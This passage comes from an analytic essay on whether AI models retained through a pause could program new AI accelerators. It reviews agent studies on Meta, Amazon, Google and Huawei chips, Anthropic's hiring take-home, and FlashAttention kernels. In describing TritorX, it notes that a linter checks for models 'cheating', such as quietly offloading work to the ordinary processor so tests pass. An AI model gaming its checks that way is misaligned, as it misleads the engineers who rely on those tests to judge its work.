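Models may make subtler mistakes in the code around those instructions. A model could use Blackwell's new instructions correctly but then look for the results in ordinary registers, because older chips kept them there. The FORM loop that printed only x⁵ is a mistake of this type, and so are some of the errors that models make when a new library version changes a familiar function.

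More terms would change meaning if the team switched chip suppliers. A Google TPU has one or two large cores, for example, while Nvidia counts thousands of small ones on each GPU. A model trained on a lot of Nvidia code might misunderstand "core" in another company's manual. The team could reduce the risk by giving the model a list of terms whose meanings differ.

### Whether newer models do better

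None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The altered-rules study used models from 2025 or earlier, several of them small. Chargeishvili tested newer models, but only open-weight ones, partly because of the cost of the others.

The altered-rules results suggest that the gap narrows as models improve. Swapping meanings lowered GPT-4o mini's score on short programs by 76 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 3, though Gemini's score fell by 43 points on the longest programs, so the problem remained. The FORM results are more mixed. GLM-5.3, which is GLM-5.2 with additional post-training, did better than GLM-5.2 on Open-32 but worse on the 664 exact calculations.

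Most of the improvement seems to come from using tools well. GPT-5.4 was almost as helpless as older models when it had to write Brainfuck in a single reply, yet it solved nearly everything as an agent. Other agents from the same period did much worse, even though their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, were similar:

| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Average over four obscure languages |
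|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

Ordinary coding scores could therefore badly mislead a regulator deciding which models people may keep during a pause. Kimi K2.5 scored within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 on the Python projects but solved only about an eighth as many problems in the unfamiliar languages.

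## AI agents writing code for accelerators scarce in their training data

Since late 2025, researchers at Meta, Amazon, Google and Huawei have published tests of AI agents that write kernels for their companies' own chips. Little public code exists for most of these chips, so the agents face a similar problem to a retained model that has to write code for an accelerator released after its cutoff.

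### Meta's MTIA

PyTorch includes hundreds of operators, such as exponentiation and matrix multiplication. A new chip needs a kernel for each operator that people want to run on it. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, an agent that writes these kernels for Meta's accelerator, MTIA. It writes them in Meta's version of Triton and uses two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Code World Model (CWM). Neither model received further training on MTIA code.

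For each operator, TritorX goes through a loop:

1. The model reads PyTorch's description of the operator and three hand-written MTIA kernels for other operators, then writes a kernel.
2. A linter, which inspects code without running it, looks for functions that MTIA's Triton lacks. It also looks for cheating, such as handing the work to the server's ordinary processor.
3. The compiler translates the kernel for the chip.
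4. A test program runs the kernel on an MTIA chip and compares the results with the same calculation on an ordinary processor. It stops at the first failure.
5. If the kernel crashed, a debugger extracts details such as the faulty memory access.
6. The model receives the error, or the wrong numbers beside the right ones, and revises the kernel.

The model can write up to 15 versions in one attempt, and each operator gets up to three attempts.

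In one published example, the model wrote logsigmoid, an operator used in loss functions. The first version used log1p, a standard function that MTIA's Triton lacks, so the linter returned the list of permitted functions. The compiler rejected the second version because one of its functions didn't accept 16-bit numbers. The third version converted the numbers to 32 bits first and passed.

That version still seems to have a bug. It calculates −log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is almost exactly −100 when x = −100. But e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit number, so with standard arithmetic the kernel would return minus infinity. Engineers normally rearrange the formula to avoid this. The tests apparently included no such input, but a long training run might, and a single infinite value can ruin the weights.

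Hammond and colleagues started with 629 operators and removed those that needed complex or random numbers, or had too many tests for their equipment. Of the remaining 568, TritorX wrote kernels for 481 (84.7%) that passed all their tests, more than 20,000 in total. This figure pools many runs with different settings. In a single run, gpt-oss-120b covered 72.0% of the operators and CWM covered 55.3%. Pooling just two CWM runs raised its coverage to 64%, and a team restarting training could also pool repeated runs.

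The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each one helped:

| Version of TritorX, single run | CWM | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Without the linter | 48.9% | 68.7% |
| Without summaries of long compiler logs | 48.2% | 71.5% |

The stronger model depended less on both. Its losses are small enough that some of the difference could be chance.

The most relevant test for a restart is probably a single run on a simulator of a future MTIA chip, in which gpt-oss-120b covered 73.1% of the operators, about the same as on the existing chip. The model's stated cutoff is mid-2024, and in December 2025 Meta was still using such simulations to find problems before manufacturing a chip. The compiler was also unfinished, since the researchers were reporting failures and missing features to Meta's compiler and chip engineers. However, the future chip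 is from the same family and accepts the same style of Triton code, so this was a much smaller change than moving to an unrelated design.

TritorX can also write kernels for training. Hammond and colleagues recorded every operator in one training step of four models, including the backward pass, and tested kernels on the recorded inputs. Coverage ranged from 80% to 87%. Three were recommendation models, and the smallest was NanoGPT, a simple language model. None was close to the scale of a frontier training run.

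### Why the manual didn't go in the first prompt

Hammond and colleagues first tried describing the hardware requirements and the differences from ordinary Triton in the model's initial prompt. This took a lot of manual work and did not scale. They say documentation for an accelerator lags behind the rest of its software. Simple prompts without MTIA documentation reportedly worked best, but they give no figures for the prompts that included it.

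Error messages come from the installed compiler, while a manual may describe an older version. Long prompts can also make a model perform worse, which is why TritorX summarises compiler logs. Documentation can still be useful, but both problems are reasons to give the model relevant passages when it needs them rather than everything at the start.

Another team at Meta, the KernelEvolve Team (2026), took that approach in *KernelEvolve*. Its agent has a permanent store of information about each accelerator's constraints, and it retrieves the relevant parts and adds them to the prompt as it works. According to the team, this lets models write kernels even for proprietary chips that are absent from their training data. The team tested 160 PyTorch operators on three hardware platforms, and all 480 combinations gave correct results.

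That doesn't show retrieval is better than TritorX's method, because TritorX attempted 568 operators and the 160 may have been easier. The team also reports that kernels for Meta's own products ran up to 17 times faster than PyTorch's versions.

*KernelEvolve* explains why covering every operator matters so much. A single operator with no kernel on the accelerator can stop the whole model from running there, so Meta may have to run part of the model on separate servers or delay using the chip for it. A slow kernel only adds some running time. An agent that fills in hundreds of minor kernels would therefore be useful for a restart even if none of them were fast.

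### Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs

Programmers write kernels for Amazon's Trainium in a language called NKI. In *AccelOpt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an agent speed up 14 NKI kernels that already worked, most of them from Amazon's compiler. One model reads measurements of how the kernel uses the chip and proposes a change. A second model writes the new code, and a third summarises which changes helped or hurt.

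The agent could write about 2,300 versions of each kernel over 16 rounds, keeping the six best after each round. The kernels' average speed rose from 49% to 61% of the theoretical maximum on Trainium 1 and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. Nobody gave the agent expert advice on optimising for these chips.

Open models did this for between $139 and $223, depending on which one wrote the code. Many independent attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 gave about the same improvement but cost about $5,800. But the agent hardly improved one small matrix problem, whose dimensions used only half the native width of Trainium's matrix unit, and for three rounds it produced no correct version.

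Google's test started from ordinary model code instead of working kernels. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 operations written in JAX, which it had to rewrite as kernels in Pallas, Google's kernel language for TPUs. Without feedback, the model wrote a correct kernel for 10 of the 50 operations in 100 independent attempts at each. When it received compiler errors, test results and timings, it solved 48 in a typical run of at most five rounds, and it solved each of the 50 in at least one of five runs.

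The agent could search a collection of TPU documentation, from which the researchers excluded hand-tuned kernels. This is only a partial control, because Gemini may well have seen public TPU kernels during training. The tests were also lenient, usually accepting results within about 1% of the right answer, and for a few tasks within about 10%. A team would probably want stricter tests before using such kernels in a months-long training run.

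The combined results were on average 1.62 times as fast as code from XLA, Google's compiler. That average counts any kernel slower than XLA's as a tie, and only 34 of the 50 kernels were faster. XLA handles plain matrix multiplication so well that both the agent and Google's experts improved on it by just 3%. The agent gained much more on some other code. For example, it cut the time for the forward and backward passes of one part of the Qwen3-Next model from 84.5 milliseconds to 18.0.

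### Huawei's Ascend

Ascend chips are harder to write code for when a model's training data on accelerators mostly covers GPUs. In Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language, a programmer must write code that copies data into small on-chip memories, does the calculation and copies the results back, using queues to coordinate the separate units that do each part. *From Experience to Expertise* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 92% of a set of basic tasks in CUDA but only 14% in Ascend C.

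Wen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *AscendCraft*, designed a simpler language for the model to write in before producing Ascend C. This intermediate language resembles Triton and omits details such as how data is aligned in memory, but keeps the division into copying data in, computing, and copying results out. Experts wrote sample programs for each type of operator. The model translates its program into Ascend C in up to four steps, with a compiler check after each.

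Wen and colleagues had a model write kernels in a new language instead of directly in Ascend C, which produced correct kernels for 47 of 52 operators. Claude Sonnet 4 had solved only 13% of tasks when it wrote Ascend C directly, though the two results may involve different models. Wen and colleagues left out matrix multiplication and convolution because Ascend's interfaces for them don't fit the new language well. The omission matters because training depends heavily on matrix multiplication.

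Fan and colleagues' agent, SAGE, writes notes about what it learned from each task and retrieves relevant ones later. It must record which notes it used before it can test a kernel. Notes that contribute to successful kernels move up the ranking, and those that help with several operators are kept in the prompt permanently.

They tested SAGE on 88 operators with three frozen models, meaning models whose weights stay the same throughout. Each model had up to 30 rounds per operator. The table shows the percentage of operators for which it found a correct kernel:

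| Model | No notes from other tasks | Fixed collection of notes | Earlier method of learning from notes | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.1 | 21.6 | 26.1 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.2 | 37.5 | 56.8 | 64.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.0 | 59.1 | 84.1 | 95.5 |

GLM-5.2 solved 16 of the 18 hardest tasks, nearly all of which involve matrix multiplication or attention. In a separate test of the same 18, SAGE solved 7 when it started with them and 14 when it first worked through 25 easier ones. A team with a new chip would therefore do well to begin with simple kernels, even ones it doesn't need.

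Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Experience*, point out that an agent can only remember what it has tried, and it rarely tries techniques it doesn't know about. Their system, AscendEvolve, searches 236 sources, including official guides, installed files and Huawei's operator code. It filters them by software version, because a passage for the wrong version can lead to code that looks right but won't compile. If a source conflicts with a test on the chip, the system uses the test result.

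They compared AscendEvolve with Reflexion, a simpler method in which a model reflects on its failures and tries again. Both used GPT-5.5 on 53 operators with 20 test cases each:

| Difficulty | Operators | Reflexion: correct cases | AscendEvolve: correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 8 | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Level 2 | 16 | 99.1% | 85.6% |
| Level 3 | 21 | 61.2% | 59.8% |
| Level 4 | 8 | 4.4% | 35.0% |
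| All | 53 | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The documents helped with the hardest operators but didn't raise the overall success rate. When Chen and colleagues removed the documents from AscendEvolve, its success rate on Level 3 fell from 59.8% to 40.2%. But Reflexion got 61.2% without them, so part of that drop probably reflects how heavily AscendEvolve's design relies on documents. AscendEvolve's correct kernels tended to be faster, which accounts for most of its higher overall benchmark score.

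### Correct code and fast code

| System | Chip | Correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TritorX | MTIA | 481 of 568 operators | Not tested |
| KernelEvolve | MTIA and GPUs | 480 of 480 combinations | Up to 17 times PyTorch |
| AccelOpt | Trainium 1 and 2 | Started from working kernels | 61% and 59% of theoretical maximum |
| MaxKernel | TPU v6e | 50 of 50 tasks | 1.62 times XLA on average |
| AscendCraft | Ascend 910B2 | 47 of 52 operators | 24 of 52 at least matched PyTorch |
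| SAGE with GLM-5.2 | Ascend 910C | 84 of 88 operators | 73 of the 84 beat PyTorch's Ascend version |

The speeds are hard to compare because the baselines differ so much. XLA is a mature compiler and difficult to beat. PyTorch's ordinary mode runs operators one at a time, so a kernel that merges several of them can be faster just because it accesses memory less often. One of SAGE's kernels was 71 times as fast as PyTorch's version, probably more because PyTorch's version was slow than because the agent's was good. Another ran at 0.38 times PyTorch's speed.

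The theoretical maximum is a better guide to how much of a chip's capacity goes unused, although real kernels rarely reach it. Human experts also need time to get close to it. Zhang and colleagues note that after Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach 37% of the chip's peak speed and another year to approach 85%.

A kernel can pass every test and still be very slow. In one TritorX example, the kernel for layer normalisation, a routine step in language models, reads its input from memory one number at a time. Triton is designed to work on whole blocks, so this kernel probably runs at a small fraction of the speed the chip allows. TritorX never times its kernels, so the model gets no feedback that would lead it to fix the problem.

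How much a slow kernel matters depends on its share of training time. Suppose that, with good kernels, matrix multiplication takes 60% of each training step and layer normalisation takes 1%. Running layer normalisation ten times slower would lengthen the step by 9%, while running matrix multiplication at half speed would lengthen it by 60%. A team could therefore accept slow code from an agent for most operators and reserve its best engineers and most of its testing time for the few that take up the most time. It could also use the chip company's own matrix library, if there is one.

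These results also don't cover most of what a large cluster needs to work. Zhang and colleagues tested kernels on a single core with no communication between chips, and the benchmarks for the other systems consist mainly of individual operators.

### Ways to bring a frozen model up to date

The systems use different ways of giving a model information about a chip, and each has its own costs:

| Method | What people have to supply | Computing power | Working chips |
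|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Current manuals, installed files, vendor code | Inference for searching and reading | None until testing |
| Execution feedback | A compiler, tests and a trusted reference calculation | Inference, for anything from a few to thousands of versions per kernel | A simulator for correctness, real chips for speed |
| Stored experience | A series of practice tasks with tests | Inference on all of those tasks | The same as for execution feedback |
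| Intermediate language | Experts to design the language, samples and translation rules | A modest amount of inference | A few for testing |
| Fine-tuning | Many good kernels, and access to the model's weights | Training | Chips for training, and the new chip for checking examples |

Execution feedback seems to matter most, because all of these systems use it in some form. It also takes little compute. TritorX used 200 MTIA chips and finished 95% of a run in two hours, or about 400 chip-hours, although the slowest operators took another six to eight hours. A team would need at least a few working chips or a good simulator to start. A team breaking an agreement might have chips but no simulator, since chip companies don't usually share them.

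An intermediate language needs more expert work than the other approaches before it is useful. Someone has to understand the new chip well enough to decide which details the model can ignore, and nobody outside the manufacturer would understand it that well in the first weeks. Once the language exists, any number of models can use it.

One model's stored experience can help another. When Fan and colleagues gave GLM-5.2's notes to the two weaker models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 64.8% with its own notes to 72.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose from 31.8% to 40.9%. If people used agents to write inference kernels throughout a pause, the agents' notes would accumulate as text. A retained model could read them at the restart without any change to its weights, so a ban on fine-tuning wouldn't prevent this. The notes would contain little about the backward pass, but much of their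 information about memory, alignment and compiler errors would still apply.

AscendKernelGen, the fine-tuned system for Ascend, instead puts the knowledge into the weights. Fan and colleagues say that such systems need scarce expert data and a lot of computing power, but they are promoting a rival method and don't compare the two on the same model and tasks. For Gleam and MoonBit, further training worked much better than documentation, so fine-tuning might well help here too. Since good examples would be scarce at first, a team could begin with execution feedback, keep the kernels that pass, and fine-tune on those later if the rules allow it.

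### How much the models already knew

GPT-5.2's drop from 92% in CUDA to 14% in Ascend C suggests that a model's first attempts depend heavily on how much of that language was in its training data. Trying again without new information doesn't help much, as Gemini's 100 attempts per TPU task showed. Feedback and notes can make up for much of this missing knowledge. GLM-5.2 solved more than twice as many Ascend operators with SAGE as it did without notes from other tasks.

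Tools and notes don't make up for a weak model, though. With the same tools, SAGE solved 95.5% of the operators with GLM-5.2 and 31.8% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Giving Qwen3-Coder-Next the notes from GLM-5.2 raised its score to only 40.9%. On a set of 16 harder Ascend operators, GLM-5.3 solved 13 and GLM-5.2 solved 11. The stronger models have some advantage that notes about the chip don't supply, perhaps a better grasp of kernels in general or more skill at finding bugs.

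In AccelOpt, the choice of model for planning changes mattered less than the choice of model for writing the code. Replacing gpt-oss-120b as the planner with a much smaller or larger model changed the average speedup by only 0.001, while using a small Qwen model to write the code lowered it from 1.235 to 1.197. Quite small models seem able to come up with general ideas for speeding up a kernel, such as reusing a result instead of recalculating it, but turning an idea into valid code for an unfamiliar chip is harder.

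These results are fairly encouraging for retained models. A frontier model from 2026 would keep its general understanding of kernels and its debugging skill through any pause, and it would mainly lack details that a compiler, a manual or someone else's notes can provide. But the models in these tests already had some relevant knowledge. GLM-5.2 solved 42% of the operators without notes from other tasks, so it may have seen some Ascend code in training. MTIA is a better test of unfamiliar hardware, because Meta built it for its own use and public examples are scarce.

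### What people had already built

Arguably, engineers had done the hardest part before any of these agents started. Meta's version of Triton keeps the meaning of ordinary Triton wherever it can, so the models already knew the language from GPU code. Meta's compiler then translated it for MTIA's very different cores. Hammond and colleagues say that clear, detailed error messages are important to making the method work, and Meta's engineers had to write those too. Like Triton, Pallas and NKI let programmers write kernels in a form of Python.

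The Ascend results partly address this objection. Models do badly in Ascend C at first because it isn't much like CUDA, but SAGE still solved 84 of 88 operators with a frozen model. Ascend does share some basic ideas with GPUs and TPUs, such as a special unit for matrix multiplication and small, fast memories next to it. A chip from 2032 would probably share them too, since Google's TPUs kept nearly the same organisation for eight years.

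PyTorch's operator tests already exist, and the reference calculation runs on an ordinary processor, so a team could use both with almost any new chip. The linter took some work, but gpt-oss-120b lost only about three percentage points without it.

The compiler is much harder to replace. If a pause stopped only training, the chip company would supply a compiler for its inference customers, and the team could use it much as TritorX used Meta's. After a long hardwired pause, a new training chip might have only a rough compiler or none, and without one an agent would have no compiler error messages to learn from. The simulator run shows that a model can work with a compiler that still has gaps, but none of these studies tested a model on writing the compiler itself.

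Many of the SAGE researchers also work for Huawei, which makes the Ascend chip, so they could ask its engineers for help that outsiders could not get. Chen and colleagues are based at universities and a research institute, and their agent got 69% of test cases right on Ascend. People outside Huawei could therefore get a general-purpose model to write a good deal of working Ascend code from the available documentation and a chip to test on. Their benchmark differs from the one for SAGE, so the lower figure doesn't show how much inside help improves results.

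## People and models compared on unfamiliar machines

Few of the tests on company chips gave engineers the same tasks as the agents, so they don't show whether people would learn a new chip faster. The most direct comparison comes from a hiring test at Anthropic, in which job applicants and Claude models both optimised code for a fictional accelerator. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test and how successive Claude models forced the company to redesign it.

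### A chip that exists only in a simulator

Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team, wanted to hire people with good fundamentals who could learn the specifics on the job, so the test requires no knowledge of any real accelerator. Over 1,000 applicants have completed it since early 2024. They receive a simulator of the chip and a slow program, and must make the program give the same answers in fewer clock cycles.

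The machine resembles a TPU, with a small fast memory and instructions that bundle work for several units. In a single cycle, it can do 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, 6 operations that each work on eight numbers, 2 loads from memory, 2 stores and a branch, according to *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), a programmer's account of one attempt. In *anthropic performance takehome*, trirpi reports that the starting program does one thing at a time and takes 147,734 cycles.

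In the public version, the program moves 256 items through a tree for 16 rounds. In each round, it reads the number at each item's current position and uses it to choose that item's next branch, for a total of 256 × 16 = 4,096 reads. If each read needs its own load, a chip that does two loads per cycle needs at least 2,048 cycles. A faster program has to avoid some of the loads. For example, the tree has very few positions near the top, so a program could load those numbers once and reuse them for all the items.

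### People and Claude on the same task

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored better if they had given the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of the applicants within the four-hour limit. Hume made the problem harder and cut the limit to two hours. The new version worked until Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour.

At that point Opus 4.5 stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that memory bandwidth ruled out anything faster. After Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. Its score after two hours matched the best by a person in the same time, and that person had used Claude 4 heavily.

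Anthropic later released the test to the public. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists scores for some newer models, and *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* gives one for Gemini 3 Pro. In this table, a harness is software that runs a model for long periods and feeds its results back to it:

| Who | Time and setting | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness | 2,164 |
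| Gemini 3 Pro | About 30 minutes in an evolutionary search | 2,160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session | 1,790 |
| Best person within the limit | Two hours, with Claude 4 | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Three hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |
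| Programmer, February 2026 | No time limit | 1,218 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Four hours | 999 |

Opus 4.5 improved from 1,487 to 1,363 cycles when given a better harness and more time, presumably with the same weights. Engineers could make similar improvements during a pause.

When Hume wrote, the fastest human solution produced with unlimited time was substantially faster than anything Claude had achieved. Hume doesn't give that solution's cycle count, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has since beaten it.

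Fable 5's score also calls for some caution. People had published their methods by February 2026, and a later model might have been trained on them. But Opus 4.8 may have been trained on the same material and scored only 1,378, so the published methods probably don't fully explain Fable 5's score. Paradigm also describes its model scores as single runs that others may not be able to reproduce.

Scores near 1,000 may depend more on search than on learning the machine. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains that at that level, almost every cycle needs the same balance of work across the chip's units. The programmer has to choose the instructions and their order together, from a vast number of combinations. An agent that tries thousands of them has an advantage, even if it understands the chip no better than a person does.

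### Puzzles that Claude couldn't solve

Hume's first idea for a replacement came from a difficult kernel at Anthropic. The task was to rearrange data in a TPU's registers without several accesses competing for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 rearranged the whole computation instead, a shortcut Hume hadn't considered. After Hume blocked the shortcut, the model failed at first but succeeded with more time to think.

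Hume thinks this was the wrong problem to choose, because engineers on many platforms have struggled with it and the model had plenty of examples to draw on. That is encouraging for a retained model, because many of the difficulties in programming a chip from 2032 could be the same as on older chips.

The second replacement uses puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set, inspired by Zachtronics programming games. In one of these games, each chip holds only about ten instructions and one or two stored values. When there is no room to store another value, players sometimes have to use the program's current position in the instructions to record information. Applicants try to write the shortest correct program and have to build their own debugging tools.

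Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle. Hume then wrote more puzzles and confirmed that colleagues who knew less about them could still beat the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* attributes the model's poor performance to the rarity of such tasks in training data. The scoring may also matter, since these puzzles reward the shortest program. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems in four obscure languages when it only had to get the right answer.

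Opus 4.5 is now several models old, and newer ones might do better, but the result suggests that a 2026 model may not cope with every possible design. The original test would be the better guide if chip companies kept roughly the organisation of today's accelerators, but people might learn a new design faster than models if it were as restrictive as the puzzles.

### How far the hiring test carries over

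The fictional chip is easier to learn than a real one because its simulator fully describes its behavior and the applicant can see what every instruction does. A real chip has bugs and undocumented limits, and an engineer may need days to work out whether a problem comes from the code or the compiler.

The two-hour time limit favours models because, according to Hume, people typically spend half of it reading and understanding the problem. That hour would hardly matter in a project that lasts months.

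Applicants may also be less skilled than the specialists a frontier lab could hire. But the best two-hour score came from a person working with Claude, so an unaided person would probably need longer to reach it. A team restarting training would also combine people with a model.

Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the post is also a recruitment advertisement. I would normally discount such a result heavily, but I discount this one less because the company lost a working hiring test when the model succeeded at it, and because anyone can now run the test.

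Hume says performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do, but more of their work is now difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis and working out how to check that systems give correct results. They also simplify the code that Claude writes. A team setting up a large training run would need all of these skills, which Hume says are hard to test objectively in a short time.

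### How long experts took on Hopper and Blackwell

People can take years to learn to use a real chip well. One example is attention, the step in which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. Nvidia described the H100, a Hopper chip, in 2022. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) found in *FlashAttention-3* that the previous version of their attention kernel reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed, while their new version reached 75%.

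FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on Blackwell's B200 because the matrix instructions changed. Nvidia described Blackwell in 2024, and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) reported a kernel that reached 71% of the B200's peak. The papers on both kernels appeared about two years after Nvidia described the hardware each was written for.

Experts needed less than two years. Companies can't use a chip on the day Nvidia describes it, and Zadouri and colleagues released their code before the paper. Customers also had Nvidia's own library, cuDNN. FlashAttention-4 was at most 1.3 times faster than the version of cuDNN that Zadouri and colleagues first compared it with. Both papers have authors from Nvidia, so these teams had more help than an outside team could expect.

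Attention multiplies two matrices, takes exponentials of the result, and multiplies again. On the H100, the exponentials for a typical model take about half as long as the multiplications. Besides using new instructions, FlashAttention-3 saves much of this time by alternating between two groups of threads, so that one group calculates exponentials while the other multiplies.

Blackwell doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, from 4,096 to 8,192 operations per cycle in each of the chip's processors, but left exponentials at 16 per cycle. For a block of 128 by 128 results, with 128 numbers describing each token, the two parts now take the same time:

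- Multiplication: 4 × 128³ ÷ 8,192 = 1,024 cycles
- Exponentials: 128² ÷ 16 = 1,024 cycles

Zadouri and colleagues therefore calculate some exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic units. The B300, a later chip in the same generation, does 32 exponentials per cycle, which makes this technique less useful.

A retained model could do this arithmetic from a specification sheet and find the bottleneck in minutes. Turning the answer into a fast kernel is much harder, and people were still finding speedups after FlashAttention-4. In September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah reported a further 7.3% average improvement on the B200 in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*.

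### Agents against expert kernels on Blackwell

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 for seven days without human intervention to optimize an attention kernel on Blackwell GPUs. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN.

One of the agent's improvements was to divide registers differently. Each of the chip's processors has a fixed number of them. FlashAttention-4 gives 192 to each of eight groups of threads, 80 to each of another four, and 48 to each of the last four. The agent found that the groups with 80 were running out and having to use slower memory. It changed the numbers to 184, 88 and 56, keeping the total the same, which made one type of attention 2.1% faster.

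However, the agent could read Blackwell's documentation and FlashAttention-4's source code. It improved on the experts' work but didn't have to discover how to use the chip.

In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told agents to beat existing Blackwell kernels without looking at them. The agents, mostly running Claude Fable 5.1, received a goal and a few rules but no documentation or testing software for kernels. Their kernels beat open-source libraries on 8 of 10 operations. On the backward pass of attention, which training needs, their kernel ran 1.14 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, but on the forward pass it ran 0.77 times as fast. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because each session tuned a kernel for inputs of one size, while a library has to handle many sizes.

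Agents can do much worse when they have to handle many cases at once. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 documentation, profiler reports and notes from earlier attempts. The agent had to write an attention kernel that worked well in 26 configurations on a Hopper chip. After 62 hours and $660, its kernel had reached half the speed of FlashAttention-3, with almost all of the progress made in the first 45 hours.

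They then had a person steer a general coding agent with short messages. When the person asked which configurations were lowering the average, the agent found that several were still using a very slow backup program. Fixing this raised the speed of the agent's code from 0.44 to 0.96 times that of FlashAttention-3 in four hours, and it eventually reached 1.13 times.

With the same kind of help, an agent wrote a Blackwell kernel that averaged 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4. But cuDNN was often faster than FlashAttention-4, and the agent's kernel averaged only 1.07 times the speed of the fastest available kernel for each case. The Hopper comparison also used a single run of each method, and the steered agent had already spent two days on a related task.

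The person wrote no kernel code, and Oliaro and colleagues say that no large gain came after a message that supplied missing information. The useful questions led the agent to measure something new or reconsider a supposed limit. Hume's hint to Opus 4.5 worked similarly. On a new chip, nobody would have a faster kernel to prove a limit false, though engineers could calculate a target from the chip's specifications. Oliaro and colleagues haven't yet tested their method without a faster kernel for comparison.

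None of these three studies is a clean test of a model on hardware released after its cutoff. CUDA supported Blackwell before the training cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than all the Claude models in the studies. The models' training data therefore probably included some Blackwell code, and the latest models' data may have included FlashAttention-4. Testing a model from 2023 would avoid this problem, but it would be much weaker than the models available after a pause in 2027.

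### Learning games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a more general ability to learn. Its small interactive games don't explain their rules, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness.

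New models released over six months therefore removed much of what had looked like a basic human advantage. A pause would stop that kind of progress, so it matters a great deal which models exist when it starts. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. Better software around a model can evidently also make a large difference.

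Scores on these games are still weak evidence of how well a model would program a new chip. The games hide their rules, while a new accelerator usually comes with a manual and a compiler that reports errors. A model could be bad at guessing rules but good at following a manual. It could also do well on the games and still program the chip poorly, because the games don't test whether it can write fast code.

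### What "as readily" could mean

Whether old models can learn a new chip as readily as people depends on what we measure. Measured by time taken, models are already ahead on small, well-defined tasks. Opus 4.5 did in a casual session what only the best applicant managed in two hours. The comparison is less clear for larger tasks, because people took months to write the best attention kernels but mostly started without an expert solution for the same chip.

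Models are also cheaper than people, as long as they keep making progress. Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles on the hiring test for about $3. Running it for another two hours brought the total to $9 and hardly improved the result. The unaided agent on Hopper cost about $11 an hour, far less than an engineer, but its last 17 hours produced almost nothing.

Final quality may matter less than the other measures. If the forward pass of attention takes 10% of each training step, a kernel that runs at 0.77 times the speed of the best one would lengthen the step by about 3%, which would add about five days to a six-month run. A team would probably accept that rather than wait months for experts to write a better kernel.

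The amount of help a model needs is harder to judge. The person in the experiments by Oliaro and colleagues sent 162 messages across the Hopper and Blackwell projects. If each took 15 minutes, including time to read the agent's results, the work would take about 40 hours. This is very little for two advanced kernels, but the person needed enough experience to know when to doubt the agent. A secret project might afford the computing time but struggle to find people with that experience, especially after a pause in which few engineers had trained a large model.

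## Moving whole training runs to new chips and networks

A team with a fast kernel for every operation could still be unable to train a frontier model. Engineers also have to divide the work among thousands of chips, keep the chips exchanging data, and find the faulty ones. One skilled lab reportedly failed at this on unfamiliar chips, even with the manufacturer's help.

### Dividing the work

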